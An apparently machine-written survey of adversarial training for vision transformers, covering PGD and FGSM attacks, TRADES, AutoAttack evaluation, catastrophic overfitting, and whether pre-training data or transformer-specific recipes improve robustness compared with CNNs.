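# Adversarial training of vision transformers, and whether more pre-training data makes them robust

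## Vision transformers, adversarial attacks and pre-training

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. A classifier takes a picture's pixels and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Modern classifiers do very well on ordinary photographs but very badly on deliberately altered ones, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Adversarial training generates such altered pictures as the network learns and trains it to label them correctly. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) still describe it as a leading defence in *SORA*.

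Researchers developed adversarial training on convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. Since 2020, a different design, the vision transformer (ViT), has matched or beaten CNNs on many benchmarks when it is first trained on a very large number of images. So it matters whether adversarial training also works on ViTs, and whether the extra data helps protect them from attacks.

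### How a vision transformer processes an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture built for text, to pictures with as few changes as possible. Its model takes a sequence of square patches instead of a sequence of words. A picture of height H and width W, cut into patches of side P, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224×224 picture with 16×16 patches gives 196, in a 14×14 grid. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence, and the network predicts the label from it.

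Self-attention then relates the patches to one another. From each vector the network computes three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares every query with every key and uses the results as weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = A v$$

Here D_h is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights for each patch add up to one. The new vector for a patch is a weighted average of the values of all patches, with the most weight on those whose keys best match its query. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel. A small two-layer network then processes each vector separately. This whole block repeats 12 times in ViT-Base, which has 86 million parameters, and 24 times in ViT-Large, which has 307 million. "ViT-B/16" means the Base model with 16×16 patches.

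A CNN has built into its design the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has very little of this built in. Its attention spans the whole image from the first layer, and its position vectors start with no information about layout, so it has to learn from examples that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

Vision transformers become more accurate with more pre-training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained the same models on three datasets of increasing size, then fine-tuned each one (a shorter second round of training) on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. ViT-L/16 reached 76.53% accuracy when pre-trained only on ImageNet-1K, 85.15% with the 14 million pictures of ImageNet-21K, and 87.12% with the 303 million of Google's in-house JFT-300M. The smaller ViT-B/16 reached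 77.91%, 83.97% and 84.15%. The larger model was therefore less accurate than the smaller one after pre-training on ImageNet-1K, but led by about one point with ImageNet-21K and three points with JFT-300M.

Heavy data augmentation can partly make up for a smaller training set. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, list the usual methods: MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another, RandAugment applies random distortions, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle. DeiT is a ViT trained this way, without a huge dataset. Two other variants change the attention mechanism. Swin limits attention to local windows that shift from layer to layer, and XCiT computes it between feature channels instead of between patches. Researchers usually compare these transformers with three CNNs: ResNet, the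 broader WideResNet, and ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows several techniques from transformers.

### Adversarial examples and the size of an attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to a real image x under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The constraint ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε.

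To find such an input, the attacker turns the machinery of training around. Training computes how the loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) depends on the network's weights, and moves the weights to lower it. An attacker with full access to the network, the "white-box" case, computes how the loss depends on the pixels and moves the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one jump of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

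$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x_0,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y))\big)$$

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient at each pixel is positive or negative. The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its value in the original picture x₀.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses an ε of 8 and an α of 2 for small colour pictures, on the usual scale of pixel levels from 0 to 255. A pixel with an original level of 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128. PGD usually starts from a random point in that range, say 127. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, whatever its size, the step adds 2 to give 129, and the clip then brings it back to 128. PGD updates every other value in the picture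 in the same way at the same time, then computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

Most papers put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the radii are easier to judge once converted back:

| Radius ε | Decimal value | Pixel levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.255 |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 4 |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 8 |

Debenedetti and colleagues call 4/255 the most studied radius on ImageNet, and 8/255 is the common choice for the small images of CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.001 is a very mild test of robustness, at about a sixteenth of the ImageNet value. It is also only about a quarter of one 8-bit pixel level, so saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its original value.

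### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation δ within the radius that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make the average of those worst-case losses small. In practice the two steps alternate. PGD perturbs a batch of pictures, and the optimiser then updates the weights as though the perturbed pictures were the training data.

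It is not obvious that this should work, since the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that such updates point in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition strictly holds for a neural network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments. They also found that small networks trained with PGD ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training on the same task succeeded.

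Adversarial training greatly improves robustness but also causes a large drop in clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared two WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The ordinary model classified 95.01% of clean test images correctly and 0.00% under a 20-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained model classified 87.25% of clean images correctly and 45.84% under the same attack.

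Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a toy case in which the two goals conflict outright. Points lie on a line, and the correct label flips at every interval of length ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, yet every point sits within ε of a boundary, so an attacker always wins. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can make it worse. Real data are less perverse than this. Still, the example explains why they split the robust error into two pieces, the ordinary errors plus the correct answers that lie too near a boundary, and built a training loss, TRADES, with a term for each:

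$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean pictures. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a clean picture and on its attacked version, without using the correct label. Implementations usually measure that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. On CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

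Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every attack step needs a gradient with respect to the pixels. Computing it takes a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Shafahi and colleagues therefore estimate that training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as normal training. *Fast is better than free* rounds this to K times. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven attack steps took 5,418, close to seven times as long. On ImageNet, one earlier team needed 128 high-end graphics processors.

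Adversarial training can be done with less compute. Shafahi and colleagues use each backward pass to update both the pixels and the weights, and they reached similar robustness on CIFAR-10 in 785 minutes. Training with a single FGSM step also takes less compute, but it can collapse, as Teymourian and colleagues describe. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, because the network has fitted itself to the one attack it trained on.

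### Measuring robustness

That collapse illustrates a general problem with robust accuracy, which is always measured under a particular attack and is overstated when that attack is weak. Attacks are most often weak because of gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines as the case where the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but PGD moves in the wrong direction or does not move at all. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking. They broke six of these completely and the other one partially. They also list warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that succeeds more often than a many-step one, or a gradient-free attack that outperforms a gradient-based one.

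Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases without hand-tuning. It contains four attacks:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR, the same search with a loss that does not change when the network's raw scores are scaled up. Cross-entropy gradients can round to zero when a network is extremely confident, and this loss avoids that trap.
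- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

Under AutoAttack, a picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In tests on 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE alone but 0.00% under all four attacks. Models with genuine adversarial training lose much less. The one from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Even so, three points is as large as many of the reported differences between architectures, so a PGD-20 figure for one model cannot fairly be compared with an AutoAttack figure for another.

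### The datasets

The datasets in this literature differ in size by a factor of about 100,000.

| Dataset | Images | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | about 13,000 | 10 easy classes taken from ImageNet-1K |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 classes, 32×32 pixels |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.3 million | 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-21K | 13 to 14 million, depending on the release | about 21,000 classes; includes ImageNet-1K |
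| JFT-300M | 303 million | about 18,000 classes; internal to Google |
| LAION-400M | about 400 million | web pictures with captions |
| DataComp-1B | about 1.4 billion | filtered web pictures with captions |

The two smallest datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, serve mainly as target tasks because they are small enough to make adversarial training practical. A CIFAR-10 picture would yield only four patches of 16×16, so Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) shrink the patches to 4×4 in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet-1K, so a model pre-trained on ImageNet-1K may already have trained on Imagenette's test pictures. Mo and colleagues use an older release of Imagenette to avoid this.

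### Two questions, and three meanings of "pre-training helps"

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that adversarial training carries over from CNNs to transformers. More pre-training data improves accuracy, but they found that pre-training on more clean images did not significantly improve robustness. Much of the later disagreement about data arises because "pre-training helps" can refer to three different procedures.

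One setup uses clean pre-training alone. The model trains on a large set of unmodified images, goes through ordinary fine-tuning, and is then attacked. Nothing in this process trains the network to keep its predictions stable under perturbation, so any robustness would be a by-product of seeing more images.

Another approach is to pre-train on clean images and then train adversarially on the target task. Mo and colleagues, for example, start from weights learned on ImageNet and train on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The large dataset supplies only the starting weights, and the claim being tested is that better starting weights make the final model more robust. Mo and colleagues stress that this is different from clean pre-training alone, because a dataset could provide no protection against attacks by itself and still be useful preparation for adversarial training.

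The remaining procedure is adversarial pre-training, which already includes attacks in the first, large-scale training stage. Debenedetti and colleagues train XCiT models this way on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tune them on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. With this procedure, adding pre-training data also gives the model more attacked pictures to learn from, but each picture takes several times as much computation as in ordinary pre-training.

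Whichever procedure a study uses, a large run usually differs from a small one in more than the amount of data, and the other differences can matter a lot. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained models on the same dataset, JFT-300M, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.73% for ViT-B/32 to 88.08% for ViT-H/14, which has seven times as many parameters and took 77 times as much computation to pre-train.

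## The case that adversarial training gives transformers no advantage

Adversarial training works on vision transformers, but two studies from 2021 suggest that it leaves them about as robust as a good CNN. This contrasts with several findings from the same year that, without adversarial training, transformers are harder to attack than CNNs.

### The lead without adversarial training

Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on publicly available ImageNet models, none of them adversarially trained. At a radius of 0.001, ViT-S/16 classified 48.1% of the attacked pictures correctly and ViT-B/16 39.8%, compared with 13.2% for ResNet50-32x4d, a CNN. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, found the same pattern with 20-step PGD. At a radius of 0.3/255, ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% of the attacked pictures and ResNet-50 misclassified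 86.3%. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reached the same conclusion with a wider range of attacks.

These radii are tiny, though. At 1/255, a single step in pixel intensity, the two error rates Benz and colleagues measured were already 97.5% and 99.5%. At 0.01, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every model Shao and colleagues tested to zero or close to it.

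The models also differed in much more than architecture, and Benz and colleagues concede that other factors are nearly impossible to rule out with public models. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, the small transformer DeiT-S led ResNet50-32x4d by 17 points at a radius of 0.001. For *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained their own DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 of similar size and clean accuracy. At the same radius, their DeiT-S led by only about four points, 22.1% to 17.8%.

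### An explanation from image frequencies

Shao and colleagues attribute the lead to the kind of detail each network learns. A picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry smooth changes of light and colour over large areas, while high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and pixel-level noise. They argue that CNNs rely more on high-frequency patterns that happen to correlate with the right label but mean little to a person, and that a faint perturbation easily disturbs them.

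To test this, they ran an ordinary 40-step PGD attack, took the finished perturbation and removed some of its frequencies:

$$x_{\text{freq}} = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{pgd}} - x_0)\odot M\big) + x_0$$

DCT is the discrete cosine transform, which turns a 224×224 picture into 224×224 frequency coefficients, and IDCT reverses it. M is a mask of ones and zeros. The low-pass mask keeps the 32×32 lowest frequencies, about 2% of the coefficients. The high-pass mask keeps a 192×192 block of high ones, about 73%. At a radius of 0.01, these accuracies remained:

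| Model | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet layers in front | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

ViT-B/16 was right ten times as often as the ResNet when only high frequencies were left in the perturbation, and slightly less often when only low frequencies were left. Adding ResNet layers in front of the transformer raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% but lowered accuracy in the high-frequency test from 33.4% to 7.3%. That fits the explanation, since convolutional layers are good at picking up edges and lines.

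The unfiltered perturbation still defeated every model. Shao and colleagues filtered it only after PGD had finished, so their test shows which part of a successful attack causes the errors, but not how well a ViT would withstand an attack restricted to high-frequency perturbations from the start.

Attacks on transformers seem to do their damage at lower frequencies than attacks on CNNs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, blurred attacked and clean CIFAR-10 pictures, then gradually restored the higher frequencies. With only low frequencies present, CNNs did almost equally well on both sets of pictures, while ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B already showed a gap of 10 to 20 points.

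Chen and colleagues also tested two adversarially trained CNNs, and these too showed a gap at low and middle frequencies. So adversarial training may remove the weakness in CNNs that gave transformers their lead. This is a guess, since the study included no adversarially trained transformers, but it would explain why the lead disappears in the experiments that follow.

### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

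Shao and colleagues adapted a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet, which expects 224×224 pictures, to the 32×32 pictures of CIFAR-10. Enlarging the pictures, the usual method, would have given an attacker 49 times as many pixels to change. To keep the radius comparable with other work, they left the pictures at 32×32 and shrank the patches to 4×4 by downsampling the learned patch matrix. The adapted model, ViT-B/4, works on an 8×8 grid of patches.

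They trained it and two CNNs at ε = 8/255, once with seven-step PGD (PGD-7) and once with TRADES. Every model trained for 20 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser for CNNs, and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 15 and 18. The only setting that differed was weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. It was 5×10⁻⁴ for the CNNs and 2×10⁻⁴ for the ViT, because the ViT underfitted at the higher value.

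| Training | Model | AutoAttack | PGD-10 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | ViT-B/4 | 47.6% | 51.7% | 85.9% |
| PGD-7 | WideResNet-34-10 | 48.4% | 52.2% | 80.3% |
| PGD-7 | PreActResNet18 | 44.4% | 48.9% | 77.3% |
| TRADES | ViT-B/4 | 49.2% | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 49.3% | 53.4% | 81.6% |
| TRADES | PreActResNet18 | 44.9% | 49.4% | 77.6% |

Under AutoAttack, the ViT scored three to four points higher than the small ResNet and about the same as the WideResNet. With TRADES, it scored half a point higher than the WideResNet under PGD-10, but this difference disappeared under AutoAttack.

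The ViT clearly beat the WideResNet only in clean accuracy, by 3.4 points with TRADES and 5.6 with PGD-7. Pre-training could explain this gap, since the ViT started from ImageNet weights and Shao and colleagues describe no such start for the CNNs. They call the experiment preliminary and conjecture that a ViT may need more data or longer training to reach its full robustness under adversarial training.

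### The collapse of single-step training

Shao and colleagues also tried the single-step FGSM method from *Fast is better than free* (2020). It starts each attack from a random point within the radius, which can prevent a collapse called catastrophic overfitting in CNNs. It did not prevent this collapse in the ViT, whose accuracy under PGD stayed close to zero. They suggest that the method may not suit pre-trained models without further adjustment.

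In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs, with three random seeds per setting, and tested the models with 30-step PGD. All three single-step methods they borrowed from work on CNNs collapsed at least once.

The outcome depended on the learning-rate schedule. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, random-start FGSM reached 43.2% robust accuracy when the learning rate dropped in steps, close to the 43.5% of two-step PGD. With a cyclic schedule, it reached 0.0% in all three runs. At 10/255, even the stepped schedule helped little, and average robust accuracy fell to 8.9%. *Fast is better than free* had already named learning-rate schedules and the number of epochs as possible triggers of this failure in CNNs, so the sensitivity is not unique to transformers.

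Blacksmith, the remedy in that study, randomly applies either FGSM through the whole network or two-step PGD through roughly the first half of the layers to each batch. Skipping the later layers makes the two-step attack take about as much compute as FGSM. Blacksmith never collapsed in the study's experiments. On CIFAR-10 it reached 40.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and training took 14,137 seconds, compared with 63,649 for ten-step PGD.

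Smaller transformers seem less prone to collapse. Teymourian and colleagues trained ViT-Small on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and measured 21.9% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 22.2% from two-step PGD. They also measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradients before and after the attack step, which stayed near 1 for ViT-Small but could drop to about 0.7 for ResNets. A value near 1 means that the loss rises almost in a straight line, so a single step finds close to the worst perturbation. Salmani and colleagues found that N-FGSM, a single-step method that often failed on ViT-B, gave the best robustness of the four methods they tried on ViT-Small.

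However, ViT-Small can also overfit to the attack it is trained on. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the FGSM-trained model of Teymourian and colleagues scored 82.4% under FGSM but 8.15% under ten-step PGD. ViT-Small may have avoided this on CIFAR-10 only because it fitted the data poorly, since even ordinary training gave only 72.95% clean accuracy.

The collapse therefore depends on model size, dataset and schedule, and does not show that transformers are hard to train adversarially in general. But the adversarial training method that needs the least compute for CNNs is unreliable for a large pre-trained ViT, which may need the slower multi-step version.

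### A size-matched comparison on ImageNet-1K

Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small CNNs, for example ViT-B with 86 million parameters against ResNet-50 with 25 million. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 reached 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-S reached 76.8%.

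Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially at ε = 4/255, using one-step PGD to save time. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. The failure resembles catastrophic overfitting, but they attribute it to data augmentation. DeiT-S normally trains on images altered by RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, and they argue that these images became too hard to learn from once the attack altered them as well.

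The fix supports their explanation. They started with weak augmentation and strengthened it over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion level from 1 to 9. This raised robust accuracy from about 4% to about 44%. Switching DeiT-S to the CNN recipe, with SGD and no strong augmentation, also prevented the collapse, but the model scored 6.6 points lower on clean images and 8.4 points lower under 100-step PGD.

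At first the rescued transformer looked clearly better than the CNN:

| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Changing the CNN's activation function removed the whole difference. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input and has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Adversarial training needs informative gradients to build its attacks, and earlier work had found that ReLU's corner weakens this training. With GELU, ResNet-50 gained 9.1 points under AutoAttack and matched DeiT-S almost exactly, so the original gap was not evidence that self-attention improves robustness.

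Models without adversarial training gave a similar result under patch attacks, which cover up to a tenth of the image with adversarial textures. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but a ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment and CutMix kept 52.4%.

Yet the same approach found an advantage for transformers on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. DeiT-S scored 12.2%, compared with 6.3% for ResNet-50 with its best training recipe. This makes it unlikely that the two architectures tied under attack only because the comparison was too insensitive to detect a difference between them.

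### How much these experiments establish

Both experiments are good evidence that adversarial training also works on transformers, but weaker evidence that transformers and CNNs end up equally robust. Neither paper gives error bars for the key figures, and even on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, chance alone would make them uncertain by about half a point. The gap of 0.1 points between ViT-B/4 and WideResNet-34-10 is therefore a tie, and so is the gap of 0.01 on ImageNet-1K.

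The CIFAR-10 comparison is biased in both directions. Pre-training probably favoured the ViT, but the training settings probably held it back, since the choice of SGD comes from work on CNNs and Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S did much worse with a CNN recipe. Twenty epochs is also very short, as other studies train for around a hundred or more. The experiment also used only 64 patches per image, which is far from the conditions ViTs were designed for. It is hard to tell how these effects balance out, but later studies did get better results from recipes made for transformers.

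The ImageNet-1K experiment is more convincing, but it is not fully matched either. Bai and colleagues equalised model size, number of epochs, attack and finally activation function. The optimiser and augmentation still differed, because ResNet-50 collapsed when trained adversarially with AdamW, the optimiser used for DeiT-S, and became unstable with strong augmentation. Shao and colleagues argue that each model should have its own tuned settings, since a shared recipe can favour one architecture, and these failures support this. The tie is best read as showing that two models of similar size did equally well, each with a recipe that allowed it to train stably.

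Work from 2025 and 2026 has not provided a cleaner test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use one batch size, one learning rate and 100 epochs for a ResNet, a DenseNet and a ViT. But their aim is to compare training methods, and identical settings made training fail for Bai and colleagues. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks many pre-trained networks that differ in their pre-training data as well as their design. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, still relies on a comparison of ResNet-50 with DeiT-S for its conclusion that self-attention gives no inherent protection. Theory has not settled the question either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier comparisons as largely empirical, with no analysis of what attention does during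 adversarial training.

Newer models are also much more robust than those in the 2021 experiments. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 with 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 14 points above the DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues at the same radius. The ViT-B/16 is four times larger and trained for 300 epochs against a three-step attack, so the gap has several possible causes. The paper also includes a ResNet-101, but it had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser, so the two models cannot be compared fairly. The 2021 tie at 35.5%, after 100 epochs of one-step training, is weak evidence about how transformers and convolutional networks would compare at higher robustness.

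## The case that transformers need their own training recipe

In the 2021 comparisons, transformers were trained with settings taken either from CNNs or from ordinary, non-adversarial training. Two studies from 2022 argue that neither choice suits adversarial training, and that this is partly why transformers only matched CNNs in those comparisons. Better settings make transformers much more robust, but they do the same for newer CNNs, so the improvement is not specific to self-attention.

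### A lighter recipe for ImageNet

After ordinary training on ImageNet-1K, the transformer XCiT-S12 reaches 82.0% accuracy, six points more than ResNet-50. Debenedetti and colleagues found that adversarial training reversed this order. When XCiT-S12 was adversarially trained with its usual settings, it reached 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, while the GELU version of ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues reached 35.51%. The usual settings come from DeiT and combine four heavy augmentations (MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing) with a weight decay of 0.05.

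Searching for better settings on all of ImageNet-1K would have taken too much computation. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore trained 32 models on a random subset of 100 classes and tested them with APGD-CE, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. Most of the runs used XCiT-N12, which has only 3 million parameters.

They first warmed up the attack radius, raising ε linearly over the early epochs instead of attacking at full strength from the start. A 20-epoch warm-up increased robust accuracy from 30.48% to 34.88% and clean accuracy from 48.46% to 56.10%.

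Next they tried all sixteen combinations of the four heavy augmentations, always keeping the basic ones (random crops, flips and small colour changes). Robust accuracy was 35.38% with all four and 39.22% with none, and clean accuracy was about ten points higher with none. Finally they varied the weight decay. A value of 0.5, ten times the usual one, gave 42.02% robust accuracy, and the six other values gave between 38.66% and 40.88%.

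They then added the three changes one after another on the full ImageNet-1K, training XCiT-S12 for 110 epochs with AdamW and a single-step attack:

| Settings | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + ε warm-up over 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. The warm-up contributed less than one point here, far less than on the small subset. Because the changes were added one at a time in a fixed order, the table does not show how much each would achieve alone.

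Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result. Robust accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as Debenedetti and colleagues increased ε. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, failed on every image that had survived the gradient-based attacks.

DeiT-S offers the fairest test of the 2021 tie because it is the transformer that Bai and colleagues used. The new recipe raised it to 37.90%, 2.4 points ahead of their ResNet-50. XCiT-S12 has a larger lead partly because its design is different.

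### Why the changes might help

Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training and needs a larger network. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that heavy augmentation brings little benefit and makes the task harder still, because the network must also resist attacks on blended and distorted pictures. The main purpose of augmentation is to keep the network from memorising its training set, and the attacks already discourage that. Stronger weight decay may then replace some of the regularisation that augmentation provided. The warm-up makes the start of training easier for a network with few built-in assumptions about images.

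The ablations show that these changes work, but not that they work for these reasons. Debenedetti and colleagues did test one possible mechanism, which is that the recipe makes cheap attacks more effective during training. They compared the loss after a k-step attack with the loss after a 200-step attack, which they treated as close to the worst case:

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

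A value near zero means that k steps do almost as much damage as 200. Throughout training, a one-step attack came closer to matching the 200-step attack on XCiT-S12 with the new recipe than on ResNet-50. On XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation and low weight decay, few-step attacks were extremely weak. Training on weak attacks is unlikely to make a network robust to strong ones, so the stronger attacks under the new recipe could explain much of its gain. But robustness could also make few-step attacks stronger, since a network that is already robust may have a smoother loss, which a single step can climb more easily.

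### Larger models and other datasets

With the same recipe, the 46-million-parameter XCiT-M12 reached 45.24% accuracy under AutoAttack and the 104-million-parameter XCiT-L12 reached 47.60%. The leading ImageNet model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was then a 68-million-parameter WideResNet-50-2 with 38.14%. But adversarial training lowered the three XCiT models' clean accuracy by about eight or nine points, from between 80.36% and 82.65% with ordinary training.

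Single-step training also had limits for the largest model, XCiT-L12. After training against one-step attacks, it did better than XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 (52.22% to 51.50%) but worse under the stronger APGD-CE (46.14% to 47.58%). Its AutoAttack accuracy was only 43.78%. Debenedetti and colleagues reached the 47.60% by training it again with two-step attacks.

The benefit carried over to smaller datasets. An XCiT-S12 trained on ImageNet-1K at 8/255, then fine-tuned adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, reached 56.14% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.37% when the ImageNet stage used the older recipe. A WideResNet-28-10 that another team had pre-trained on downscaled ImageNet images reached 54.92%.

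On Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, the lead over a CNN was much wider, at 61.74% to 34.49% for ResNet-50. But the ResNet-50 was already less robust before fine-tuning, with 19.72% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255, compared with 25.00% for XCiT-S12.

### A recipe for fine-tuning on small datasets

Mo and colleagues developed a recipe for a different situation, short adversarial fine-tuning on small datasets. They took transformers pre-trained on clean ImageNet-1K images and trained them for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, using PGD-10 at 8/255.

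The most important setting turned out to be gradient clipping. It shrinks any weight gradient g whose length exceeds a limit, here 1, but keeps its direction:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

Without gradient clipping, ViT-B's gradients exploded at the start of training, and the model ended at 10.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing among ten classes. With clipping, it reached 48.33% under AutoAttack. Clipping also raised DeiT-S from 10.00% to 47.26%. Swin-B trained successfully without clipping and gained only 0.4 points from it. Clipping made almost no difference to two CNNs.

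Mo and colleagues compared SGD with AdamW, the standard optimizer for transformers. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 49.06% with SGD and a learning rate that dropped in steps. With AdamW, it reached 46.16% with a cyclic learning rate and 46.76% with the stepped one. Swin-B also did better with SGD, and with AdamW and the stepped schedule it fell to 10.00% on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. But on Imagenette, the best SGD and AdamW runs for ViT-B differed by only 0.2 points. The Imagenette accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which implies a test set of about 500 pictures and an uncertainty of roughly two points, so the difference is too small to show which optimizer is better there.

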